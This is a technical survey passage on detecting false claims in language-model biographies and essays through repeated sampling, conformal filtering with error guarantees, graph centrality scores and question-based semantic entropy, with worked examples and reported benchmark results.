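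*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the rate of this convergence. The number of samples required for a vote to find the most probable answer grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in probability between that answer and the runner-up. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples required. The proof that the vote finds the correct answer assumes that the correct answer is the most probable one, and sampling can't test that assumption.

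An appendix to SelfCheckGPT shows how fast confidence grows if we treat samples as independent evidence. For a variant of the method that asks questions about a sentence, Manakul and colleagues assumed that a sample's answer matches the original with probability 0.8 if the sentence is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each match then multiplies the odds of truth by four. Starting from even odds, five matches give odds of 1,024 to 1, and twenty give about a trillion to one. The formula alone slightly worsened their results, which improved only after they gave less weight to samples that could not answer the question. They used the formula to rank sentences, and inflated odds do less harm in a ranking than they would as probabilities.

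All the samples come from the same model, so they share its mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at short questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A second model's answer is therefore much more independent evidence than another sample from the first, although models trained on similar text are not fully independent either.

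The samples also share a prompt, which can make them agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes an earlier audit that tested this on multiple-choice questions. When the auditors shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Some of the original agreement had come from the position of an option, not its content. Biographies have no lettered options, but a leading phrase in the prompt could have a similar effect on every sample.

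*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) divides agreement among wrong samples into two parts. The first would occur even with independent draws, because the model is more likely to give some answers to a question than others, and the second is any agreement beyond that. The first part alone is enough to make the jury argument fail.

### Two errors, only one of which shrinks

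A score can mislead in two ways. It can differ from *p* because the evaluator drew only a few samples, and *p* can be a poor guide to the truth. The first error is sampling noise. Its typical size is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m)

For a claim that each response supports with probability *p* = 0.6, the standard deviation of the score is 0.22 with *m* = 5 responses and 0.11 with *m* = 20. Halving it takes four times as many responses. At *m* = 5, the claim gets two or fewer supporting votes in 32% of runs and all five in 8%. A perfect score of five out of five is hard to reconcile with a *p* below 0.55, because such a claim would get that score less than 5% of the time. Twenty out of twenty raises that bound to 0.86.

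The second error, the gap between what the model tends to output and what is true, stays the same however many samples the evaluator draws. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the audit behind the shuffling test, indicates its size. It drew 50 samples per question, so the standard error of the agreement was at most about 0.07. Agreement and the correctness of the majority answer were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. On one benchmark of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong nearly half the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. With so little sampling noise, most of the error must come from the model's tendencies. The audit tested whole answers to benchmark questions, and the relationship could be stronger or weaker for claims in a biography.

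### What five out of five is worth

A simplified example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose a model has learned 70% of the true claims in its answers well and repeats each with probability 0.95. It repeats the other 30% with probability 0.5. Of its false claims, 80% are guesses that recur with probability 0.2, and 20% are persistent errors that recur with probability 0.95. The table shows how often true and false claims get each number of supporting votes from five samples. The last column is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which that number of votes multiplies the odds that a claim is true.

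| Supporting samples | True claims | False claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1% | 15.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18.9% | 4.6% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 10.9% | 4.5% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 16.4% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 32.8% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.9% | 26.2% | 0.04 |

A true claim is only about 3.6 times as likely as a false one to be supported by all five samples. If 70% of claims are true, roughly the rate in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, a claim with this perfect score has an 89% chance of being true. Nearly all the false claims with a perfect score are stubborn ones. If there were no stubborn claims, every false claim would recur with probability 0.2, the ratio would be about 1,700 to 1, and a claim with a perfect score would have a more than 99.9% chance of being true.

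More samples do not help with these claims. At *m* = 20, a perfect score favors truth by 3.5 to 1, which is the 70% of true claims that recur with probability 0.95 divided by the 20% of false claims that do the same. The ratio stays flat as *m* grows because the example assumes, for simplicity, that both groups recur equally often. If the stubborn errors recurred with probability 0.9 instead, twenty out of twenty would favor truth by about 10 to 1. The share of stubborn errors matters more. Reducing it from 20% to 5% in the original example would raise the limit from 3.5 to 14.

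The example also shows that samples should not be treated as independent witnesses, because each vote changes what one should expect from the next. On average, a sample repeats a true claim 81.5% of the time and a false one 35% of the time, so one supporting vote favors truth by 2.3 to 1. But once one sample has repeated a false claim, the chance that another will do so rises from 35% to 61%, since the claim is now more likely to be one the model tends to repeat. It is therefore wrong to multiply the ratio by itself for each additional sample, which would give 68 to 1 for five samples and about 22 million to 1 for twenty.

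In this example, a low score is stronger evidence of falsehood than a high score is of truth. No support in five samples favors falsehood by about 28 to 1. But the example leaves out true claims that the model seldom mentions. Real biographies contain many of these, which would lower that ratio. The ratio in favor of truth is slightly higher for four supports than for five because of the numbers chosen, but it shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a claim is more likely to be true.

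### How much more samples help

Drawing more samples improves the ranking of claims by reducing sampling noise. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.73 with one sample to 0.81 with three, 0.83 with five and 0.85 with ten. No number of samples can raise it above 0.87, because stubborn errors still score the same as well-learned facts. Without those errors, AUROC would approach 1 as the number of samples grew.

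Measurements on long answers show the same pattern. Bouchard and colleagues compared claims in biographies and short factual essays with up to ten sampled responses. They found that AUROC rose by about 0.05 to 0.07 between one sample and three, and that further samples beyond five typically added less than 0.01, which they call negligible. Manakul and colleagues, who scored GPT-3 biographies with up to 20 samples, also saw steady but diminishing gains. Their variant that estimates word probabilities from the samples needed the most samples before its performance leveled off.

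Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, found larger gains beyond five responses. They tested plain frequency scores on biographies from FActScore and on paragraphs about varied subjects from PopQA, another question-answering dataset. The table gives AUROC for different numbers of responses.

| Model and dataset | 5 responses | 10 responses | Gain |
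|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4, biographies | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3 70B, biographies | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.028 |
| GPT-3.5, PopQA | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.021 |

The gains were larger still for finding false claims, where AUPRC on GPT-4 biographies rose from 0.651 to 0.708. Bouchard and colleagues cite this study as agreeing with their result, but its results for plain frequency scores suggest a modest benefit from sampling more than five responses.

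Two differences in method may explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues took their claims from the first five responses and then counted those same responses as votes. Each claim therefore started with one nearly guaranteed vote, so five responses provided only about four informative votes. They also counted whole votes, which can tie, and doubling the number of responses breaks some of those ties. Bouchard and colleagues averaged a classifier's probabilities, which rarely tie even with a few responses.

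Five samples are therefore a sensible default when a classifier supplies probabilities, and ten may be worth the cost when a judge casts whole votes. The extra samples mainly help to distinguish claims in the middle of the range, such as those with a *p* of 0.5 from those with a *p* of 0.2. They add little evidence for a claim that every sample already supports, so an evaluator would do better to spend the money for such a claim on a second model or a search for outside evidence.

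## From scores to a filtered answer with an error guarantee

A claim that four of five sampled responses support has an unsigned frequency score of 0.8, but its chance of being true need not be 80%. In the simplified example with stubborn errors, true claims were 4.1 times as likely as false ones to get four supporting votes. That chance is therefore 91% if 70% of the model's claims are true, but 64% if only 30% are.

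The mismatch can be very large on real biographies. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people. They scored each claim by the share of additional biographies that contained it, then compared each score with the share of claims at that score that were true. The average squared gap for Llama was 0.32, or a typical gap of 57 percentage points. Giving every claim a 50% chance of being true would have produced a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.475 for the raw scores. Part of the gap may come from the automatic tool that decided whether a biography contained a claim. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled claims, reduced the average squared gap to 0.0002.

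Even well-calibrated claim scores don't give the probability that a whole answer is free of error. Multiplying the claims' probabilities can mislead because errors may not be independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name gets many facts wrong at once. Conformal filtering doesn't need calibrated scores or independent errors. It sets a threshold by checking on labelled answers which thresholds would have removed every false claim.

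### Setting the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the procedure from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns the scores of any model into predictions with a known error rate. The user chooses α, the share of filtered answers that may contain a false claim. An evaluator then collects *n* prompts, scores the claims in the model's answers and labels each claim true or false. The rest takes four steps:

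1. For each labelled prompt, find the lowest threshold above which no false claim survives. This is simply the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If the answer contains no false claims, any threshold will do, and the prompt gets a value below every possible score.
2. Sort these *n* values and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
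3. For a new prompt, score the claims in the model's answer and delete those at or below the threshold.
4. Have a language model merge the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose that an evaluator has nine labelled prompts and chooses α = 0.2. The table lists the values from step 1 in order.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the highest-scoring false claim | none | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

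Here *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.68. If a new biography has claims with scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.22, the filter keeps the first three.

A threshold of 0.68 leaves a false claim in one of the nine labelled answers, or 11%. The evaluator cannot use the seventh value, 0.56, because it would leave false claims in two of the nine, or 22%, which exceeds the tolerated share. For α = 0.1, the evaluator would need the ninth value, 0.94. For α = 0.05, *k* is 10, and there is no tenth value, so the only safe option is to delete every claim. The smallest error rate that *n* labelled prompts can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% error rate requires at least 19 prompts and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

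Frequency scores cause a problem here because whole votes from five samples allow few distinct scores. All five samples repeated the false claim that the botanist discovered her orchid, so her biography's value in step 1 is 1.0, the highest possible score. If more than about a fifth of the labelled answers contained such a claim, the threshold for α = 0.2 would be 1.0 and the filter would delete every claim in every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties by stated confidence, which lets the filter keep some of the claims that all five samples support.

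### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the labelled prompts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 prompts is equally likely. Prompts drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

Let *r* be the value that step 1 would give the new answer if someone labelled it. By exchangeability, *r* is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1 among all the values, assuming no ties. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is *k* or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). In that case every false claim in the new answer scores at or below the threshold, so the filter deletes it. Therefore

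Pr(no false claim survives) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, this probability is 8/10, exactly the 80% the evaluator asked for. Rounding *k* up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so with 50 labelled prompts the probability would be between 80% and 82%, and ties could only raise it.

The guarantee covers the surviving claims, and it extends to the final text only if merging them adds no claims. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging neither adds nor removes claims, and they prompted GPT-4 to use only the facts supplied. If the model invents a connection between two true facts while merging them, the final text contains a false claim that the filter never checked.

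The proof does not depend on what the scores measure, so the guarantee holds for any scoring function, even one that assigns random numbers, which Mohri and Hashimoto included as a baseline. The quality of the scores affects only how much text survives. If an answer has 19 true claims and 6 false ones, a perfect scoring function places all 19 true claims above the false ones, while a random order places an average of about 2.7 true claims above the highest-scoring false one. The actual threshold would usually leave even fewer, because it has to work for most of the other prompts too.

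### What filtering by frequency gained

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets: biographies, Natural Questions (real Google queries, which GPT-4 answered at length), and MATH (competition problems, for which the claims are steps in a solution). To check the guarantee, they split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring the share of fully correct answers on the other. On average, this share closely followed the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

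They then measured retention by setting the threshold for each answer on the other 49. The table gives their approximate results for frequency scoring.

| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because a current model would start from a different error rate. They still show that retention depends heavily on how many answers were correct before filtering.

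At the 80% target, the filter removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than only emptying difficult answers and leaving easy ones alone. From the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations, but kept his profession, his newspaper and his books on politics and history. It removed every claim about Luis Guillermo Rivera, whom GPT-4 had described as a Colombian high jumper. The merged answer contained only a statement that the details were uncertain and a recommendation to use a search engine.

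A guarantee can also allow some errors. Mohri and Hashimoto tried requiring only 70% of the surviving claims in a biography to be true, instead of all of them. They found that the filter then deleted fewer claims, but describe the gain as small.

Bouchard and colleagues report a more recent result from a simpler filter, which drops the lower-scoring half of the claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, it raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. It has no error guarantee, because nobody set its cut-off using labelled answers to meet a chosen error rate. The 0.90 is also a share of claims, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's figures are for whole answers. A filtered biography with twelve claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, would be free of error only 28% of the time.

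The filter also removes many true claims. About 72 of every 100 original claims were true, and the 50 that remain include about 45 of those. The filter therefore removed about 27 true claims, more than half of the 50 it deleted.

### Uneven protection across prompts

The conformal guarantee is an average over prompts, so an overall success rate of 80% could combine 95% for famous people with 65% for obscure ones. Cherian and colleagues looked for such differences in GPT-3.5 biographies of 8,516 people. They filtered claims using frequency scores and counted a filtered biography as a success if it contained at most three false claims. With a single threshold for everyone, the failure rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages were rarely viewed.

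*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when every surviving claim had to be true. With a target of 80%, a single threshold met this requirement for 74% of biographies in the group with the fewest page views and 85% in the group with the most. The threshold was too lenient for obscure subjects and stricter than necessary for popular ones.

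If the groups don't overlap, the simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. The proof then applies within every group, but each group needs its own labelled prompts. Eight labelled prompts, for example, are too few to guarantee a 10% error rate. Cherian and colleagues instead fitted the threshold as a smooth function of page views, using quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile rather than an average. Their filter met the target at every level of popularity by keeping fewer claims about rarely viewed people and more about popular ones.

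People usually belong to several groups at once. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping subgroups from attributes such as sex and from pairs of attributes. With a single threshold, the overall success rate was almost exactly on target, but the average error across subgroups reached 10 percentage points in some settings. They tried two remedies:

- **Patching** finds the subgroup whose success rate is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger subgroups. It replaces the threshold for that subgroup's members with one set on their own labelled prompts, then repeats the process until it stops helping.
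- **Regression** fits all the thresholds together, with membership of each subgroup as an input.

Both reduced the subgroup errors for both models and all the scoring functions they tried.

The same problem affects the calibration of individual claims. After Platt scaling, the average squared calibration error for Llama's frequency scores was tiny overall but 0.058 in the worst subgroup, a typical error of 24 percentage points. Including subgroup membership in the fit reduced that error to 8 points. It also slightly improved overall calibration, so knowing who a biography is about helps even an evaluator who doesn't care about differences between groups.

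These methods protect only the groups that someone thought to include. Cherian and colleagues note from earlier work that a useful guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, because the filter would have to delete nearly everything.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled prompts, but a user sets the threshold once, from a single set. If the scores have no ties, a threshold set on nine prompts with α = 0.2 has an expected success rate of 80%, but the actual rate varies between labelled sets with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to about 5.5 points with 50 prompts and 1.3 with 1,000. Fifty labelled prompts are therefore enough to demonstrate the method but too few for someone who needs to know that a particular threshold's success rate is close to 80%.

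### Letting the error level vary

A strict target can leave very little of an answer. On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues found that a frequency filter with a 90% target kept an average of 24% of the claims, while a learned combination of scores kept 39%. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, the 90% filter removed nearly all of the answer.

Alternatively, they fix how much text to keep and let the guaranteed probability vary. For the shingles question, lowering the guarantee to 63% preserved almost the whole answer. They use some of the labelled prompts to learn which error level would keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, based on features such as the answer's length and average frequency score. They use the rest to set the thresholds so that the stated probabilities are correct on average. For example, about 70% to 75% of answers with a stated probability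 in that range should contain no false claims. On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates.

Biographies were harder to filter. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive method could seldom guarantee with more than 50% probability that a filtered biography contained no false claims, so their main biography tests allow up to three.

Noh and colleagues object that an adaptive level is unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed, low error rate. When they set the adaptive method to keep about as much of each biography as their own method did, its success rate was 72%, compared with 90% for theirs. The objection is strongest when software acts on the filtered answer automatically. A reader who sees "63%" next to an answer can decide to check it, and may prefer that answer to a nearly empty one.

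### Using several models to keep more text

Noh and colleagues trace much of the lost text to step 1, in which a single false claim determines the value for the whole answer. Their method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), takes more of the answer into account. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and MACI combines their estimates using weights fitted to labelled data. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities down the list, keeping claims while the product stays at or above a threshold.

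Suppose four claims have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.59, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three. Each additional claim lowers the product because it could add an error to the answer. If the estimates are wrong or the errors are dependent, the product is not the true probability that the answer is correct. The guarantee holds even then, because MACI still sets the threshold by ranking labelled answers, separately for each group.

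The table shows the share of claims that survived each of three filters. The middle column shows the results for Cherian and colleagues' method with a fixed error level.

| Target and data | Single threshold | Threshold fitted to features | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, medical questions | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 80%, biographies | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| 90%, medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 90%, biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
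| 95%, medical questions | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| 95%, biographies | 1% | 6% | 13% |

MACI changes both the scores and the rule for using them, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributes, though Noh and colleagues found that combining models improved retention over a single model. At a 90% target, the filter still removes three quarters of the biography claims.

The 2% for a single threshold is far below the roughly half of claims that Mohri and Hashimoto kept in their biographies at the same target. Their biographies came from GPT-4, a stronger model than the GPT-3.5 that Cherian and colleagues used for the larger collection. Mohri and Hashimoto also labelled their claims by hand, while a language model labelled those in the larger collection.

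Labelling errors could have a large effect here. If an automatic checker wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false, an answer with 20 true claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one such mistake. A mislabelled true claim will often have a high score, and a single one can raise the answer's value in step 1. The filter would then delete true claims because of errors that exist only in the labels.

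### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the new prompts differ systematically from the labelled ones, and the proof then no longer bounds the error rate. For frequency scoring, changing the model, sampling temperature or way of splitting claims could also break exchangeability, because each can change how scores relate to truth.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested this by setting thresholds on the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled and applying those thresholds to answers from smaller open models. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest on MATH. Some scoring functions met the target, but filtering with them removed many more true claims, and they did not consistently meet the target with other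 models.

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of replacements rose. It returned to the target when false claims were also added to the labelled answers, as long as the evaluator did not underestimate how many false claims were in the test answers. But this also made the threshold stricter, so far more answers ended up empty.

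These experiments gave the models reference texts and scored claims by comparing them with those texts or by asking a model for its confidence. They didn't use frequency scores, so they don't show by how much a frequency filter would miss its target. The proof fails in the same way for any score. Frequency scoring might work better on inserted claims, since a false statement from another source is unlikely to recur in the model's own samples, but this would need to be tested.

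Noh and colleagues created a milder shift in the medical data by putting more of the easy questions in the labelled set and more of the hard ones in the test set. With an 80% target, MACI's success rates in three groups of questions fell to 68%, 65% and 77%. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and used it to resample the labelled questions so that they matched the test questions more closely. This changed the rates to 76%, 84% and 75%, an improvement for the first two groups and a slight decline for the third. The correction required no labels for the test questions.

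Group-wise thresholds also offer some protection when the mix of questions changes. If a single threshold succeeds for 74% of obscure subjects and 85% of popular ones, the overall rate falls toward 74% as users ask about more obscure people. If every group meets an 80% target, any mixture of those groups also meets it. Cherian and colleagues prove a general version of this result for shifts in the features used to fit the threshold. Their result covers changes in what people ask about, but not a new model that makes different mistakes about the same people.

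### Correct answers with nothing in them

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter can therefore meet the guarantee even if its non-empty answers are correct much less often than the guaranteed rate. Suppose a filter removes every claim from half of all answers, and 60% of the remaining answers are fully correct. Its success rate is 50% + 30% = 80%, but a non-empty answer has only a 60% chance of being free of error.

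Chen and colleagues propose also reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the success rate among those answers. In the example, these would be 50% and 60%. In their tests, high targets produced many empty answers and kept few true claims, whichever scoring function they used.

An answer can also keep a few claims and still be of little use. After filtering, GPT-4's biography of the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz said that she had represented her country in international competitions, including the World Championships, but no longer named her event. To detect this, Chen and colleagues also check whether the filtered text contains enough correct information to answer the original question. They apply this test separately to answers that were sufficient before filtering, so that they don't count information the model never supplied as lost in filtering.

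Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues argue in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) that deleting claims after generation is the wrong approach when a useful answer depends on several claims together. Their method samples several complete answers to a prompt and multiplies the claim scores within each. It rejects answers whose product falls below a threshold set on labelled prompts and returns one of the rest, with abstention as a fallback. Because the model wrote the returned answer as a whole, no merging step is needed to fill gaps left by deleted claims.

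In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, Emmenegger and colleagues' method kept close to the chosen error rate and produced more useful answers than a filter that deletes claims. The advantage was greatest when claims depended strongly on one another. However, their method also counts an abstention as correct, so its success rate needs the same breakdown into empty and non-empty answers. It requires the model to produce at least one good complete answer, which is difficult for a long biography of an obscure person. Deleting claims can still save a few true facts from an answer that is mostly wrong.

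## Other scores computed from repeated samples

A filter can keep more of an answer when its score is better at separating true claims from false ones. A frequency score counts the responses that support a claim but ignores what else those responses say. Graph scores address this by using the links among all the claims and responses. A frequency score also drops when a response doesn't mention the subject of the claim. Question-based scores address this by asking the model about each claim separately.

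### Graph scores

Jiang and colleagues split five responses into claims and had a language model merge these into one list of distinct claims. They then built a graph whose nodes are the responses and the claims, with a link between each claim and every response that entails it. A claim's degree, or number of links, is the number of responses that support it, so plain frequency is the simplest graph score.

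Other scores measure how central a claim is in the graph as a whole. The most successful, closeness centrality, depends on the distance from the claim to every other node, counted in links. In the form that Bouchard and colleagues use, for a graph with *R* responses and *K* distinct claims,

closeness = (R + 2(K − 1)) / (sum of the claim's distances to all other nodes).

The numerator is the smallest sum possible, with one link to each response and two to each of the other claims. A claim that every response supports therefore scores 1.

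Suppose that four responses about a chemist contain five distinct claims between them:

| Claim | Supporting responses | Frequency | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 12 | 1.00 |
| She studied in Vienna | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.86 |
| She was born in Graz | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.75 |
| She published on dyes | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.67 |
| She served in the navy | 1, 4 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.67 |

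The Graz and navy claims have the same frequency. Each is one link from two responses and three links from the other two, so its distances to the responses total 8. The Graz claim shares a response with each of the other four claims, so each is two links away and its distances to them also total 8. The navy claim shares no response with the claim about dyes, which is four links away, through response 1, the chemist claim and response 2. Its distances to the other claims therefore total 10.

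The arithmetic is simpler when some claim appears in every response, as a person's profession usually does. Responses that don't support the scored claim are then three links from it, and claims that share no response with it are four links away. Each additional supporting response shortens the total distance by two, as does each additional claim that shares a response with the scored claim. Closeness therefore ranks claims by the number of responses that support them plus the number of other claims that appear with them in at least one response.

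In real graphs, a claim usually has many more neighbors than supporting responses. Bouchard and colleagues found about three times as many distinct claims across ten sampled biographies as in the original response, or roughly 60 to 75, so a claim can have dozens of neighbors but at most ten supporting responses. Frequent claims tend to have more neighbors, so closeness and frequency usually agree. But closeness also depends on how long the supporting responses are, so an invented detail in one long response can outrank a true detail in one short response.

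Jiang and colleagues explain why closeness works by showing that false claims lie farther from other claims than true ones do. This doesn't show that closeness adds anything to frequency, because rarely supported claims also lie farther away. Their comparison of the scores is better evidence. It covers 100 subjects from each of two datasets, biographies and PopQA paragraphs, with more than 2,000 claims per setting on average. The table gives AUPRC for finding false claims with ten responses.

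| Model and dataset | Frequency | Frequency plus stated confidence | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.859 |
| GPT-4, biographies | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.751 |
| Llama 3 70B, biographies | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.850 |
| GPT-3.5, PopQA | 0.721 | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 0.572 | 0.581 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.713 |

Jiang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.8% in AUPRC. Their detailed results, averaged over five and ten responses, show a gain of 6.8 percentage points (about 10% in relative terms) over frequency plus stated confidence, and 9.3 points over plain frequency.

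Closeness also had the highest AUROC in all twelve settings. Its average lead over plain frequency was 0.043 with five responses and 0.030 with ten. Some of that lead probably comes from breaking ties, which are most common when there are few responses. With five responses, adding stated confidence to frequency raised AUROC by nearly half as much.

More elaborate measures of centrality did not generally help. Betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a claim, had a lower AUROC than plain frequency in all twelve settings. Eigenvector centrality, which gives a claim more weight if its neighbors are central, was also worse than frequency in all twelve. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk along the links visits a claim, was worse in ten.

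Building the graph also takes more computation. A model must split every sample into claims and merge them, so for ten sampled responses, Bouchard and colleagues' formula gives 31 language-model generations beyond the original response, compared with 11 for frequency scoring. The graph also needs about three times as many entailment comparisons. But it scores claims from every response, so filtering can add true claims that the original response left out.

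### Asking about one claim at a time

Question-based scores start from semantic entropy, a measure of how much a set of answers varies in meaning. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times and groups answers that entail each other. If group *i* contains a share *pᵢ* of the answers, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If five answers all give the same birth year, *H* is 0. If three give one year and the other two each give a different one, *H* is 0.95. If all five differ, it is 1.61. "In 1942" and "she was born in 1942" count as the same answer, so differences in wording don't raise the score.

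Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended this measure to biographies. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim could answer, then sampled answers and measured their entropy. Regenerating each sentence would not work, because the model might write about the person's family in one run and profession in the next, even if it knew all the facts. They tested the method on 150 hand-labeled claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online.

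Asking a direct question raises *a*, the chance that a response addresses the subject, to nearly 1. The variation in the answers should then depend mostly on *b*, the chance that a response addressing the subject makes this claim instead of a rival one. A true but minor detail, such as the botanist's term in Leeds, would no longer score low just because most biographies omit it.

That works only if the question has a single correct answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers. If five samples said comedian, comedian, writer, presenter and actress, the entropy would be 1.33. Every sample would be right, but the claim would look less certain than the birth year that got three different answers.

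Other wordings don't solve the problem. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the claim itself. A "yes" to the second question shows only that the model accepts the claim when prompted with it, which is closer to stated confidence than to independent recall. A larger unit, such as the sentence listing all five professions, allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which has one complete answer. Splitting text into the smallest possible claims helps frequency scoring but makes good questions harder to write.

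Bouchard and colleagues tested a version that uses the claim only to write the question, then scores how well the answers agree with one another, not with the claim. If a biography gives 1942 as a woman's birth year but every answer to "When was she born?" is 1943, the claim still gets a perfect score.

Bakman and colleagues avoid this by checking whether the model's answer to the question matches the claim. If it doesn't, they assign the claim the highest possible uncertainty. They compared this with two simpler ways of adapting 19 uncertainty methods to claims, which treat the claim as an answer to either the original prompt or the new question. On 50 prompts from each of two datasets, one of biographies and one of broader topics, checking a fresh answer against the claim generally worked best, and using the original prompt worked worst. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always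 beat using one, but the methods still performed worse than they did on questions with short answers.

### Three families on the same answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared these approaches on five models and two datasets. One dataset had 500 prompts for biographies, and the other had 400 prompts for short factual essays about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For frequency and graph scores, they sampled ten responses per prompt. For question-based scores, they generated one question per claim and compared one answer with five others.

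The table gives claim-level AUROC for the best variant in each family. "Entailment" here is plain frequency scoring, which averages a classifier's entailment probabilities over the sampled responses.

| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: graph | Biographies: questions | Essays: entailment | Essays: graph | Essays: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
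| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

Entailment was best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten settings. Graph scores led in eight, but their average lead over all ten was only 0.002. Even that slightly overstates their advantage, because the graph column reports the highest of five measures in each setting. The highest measure varied between settings, and an evaluator would have to choose one in advance. Closeness, the best measure in Jiang and colleagues' tests, matched or slightly beat entailment on biographies and fell about 0.01 behind it on the essays.

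Question-based scores were 0.08 to 0.16 lower than entailment, and semantic entropy reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Stated confidence, which needs no samples, generally did better than the question-based scores. The question-based scores also need the most text generation. For 25 claims, writing one question per claim and sampling six answers to each takes about 176 generations, including one to split the original response.

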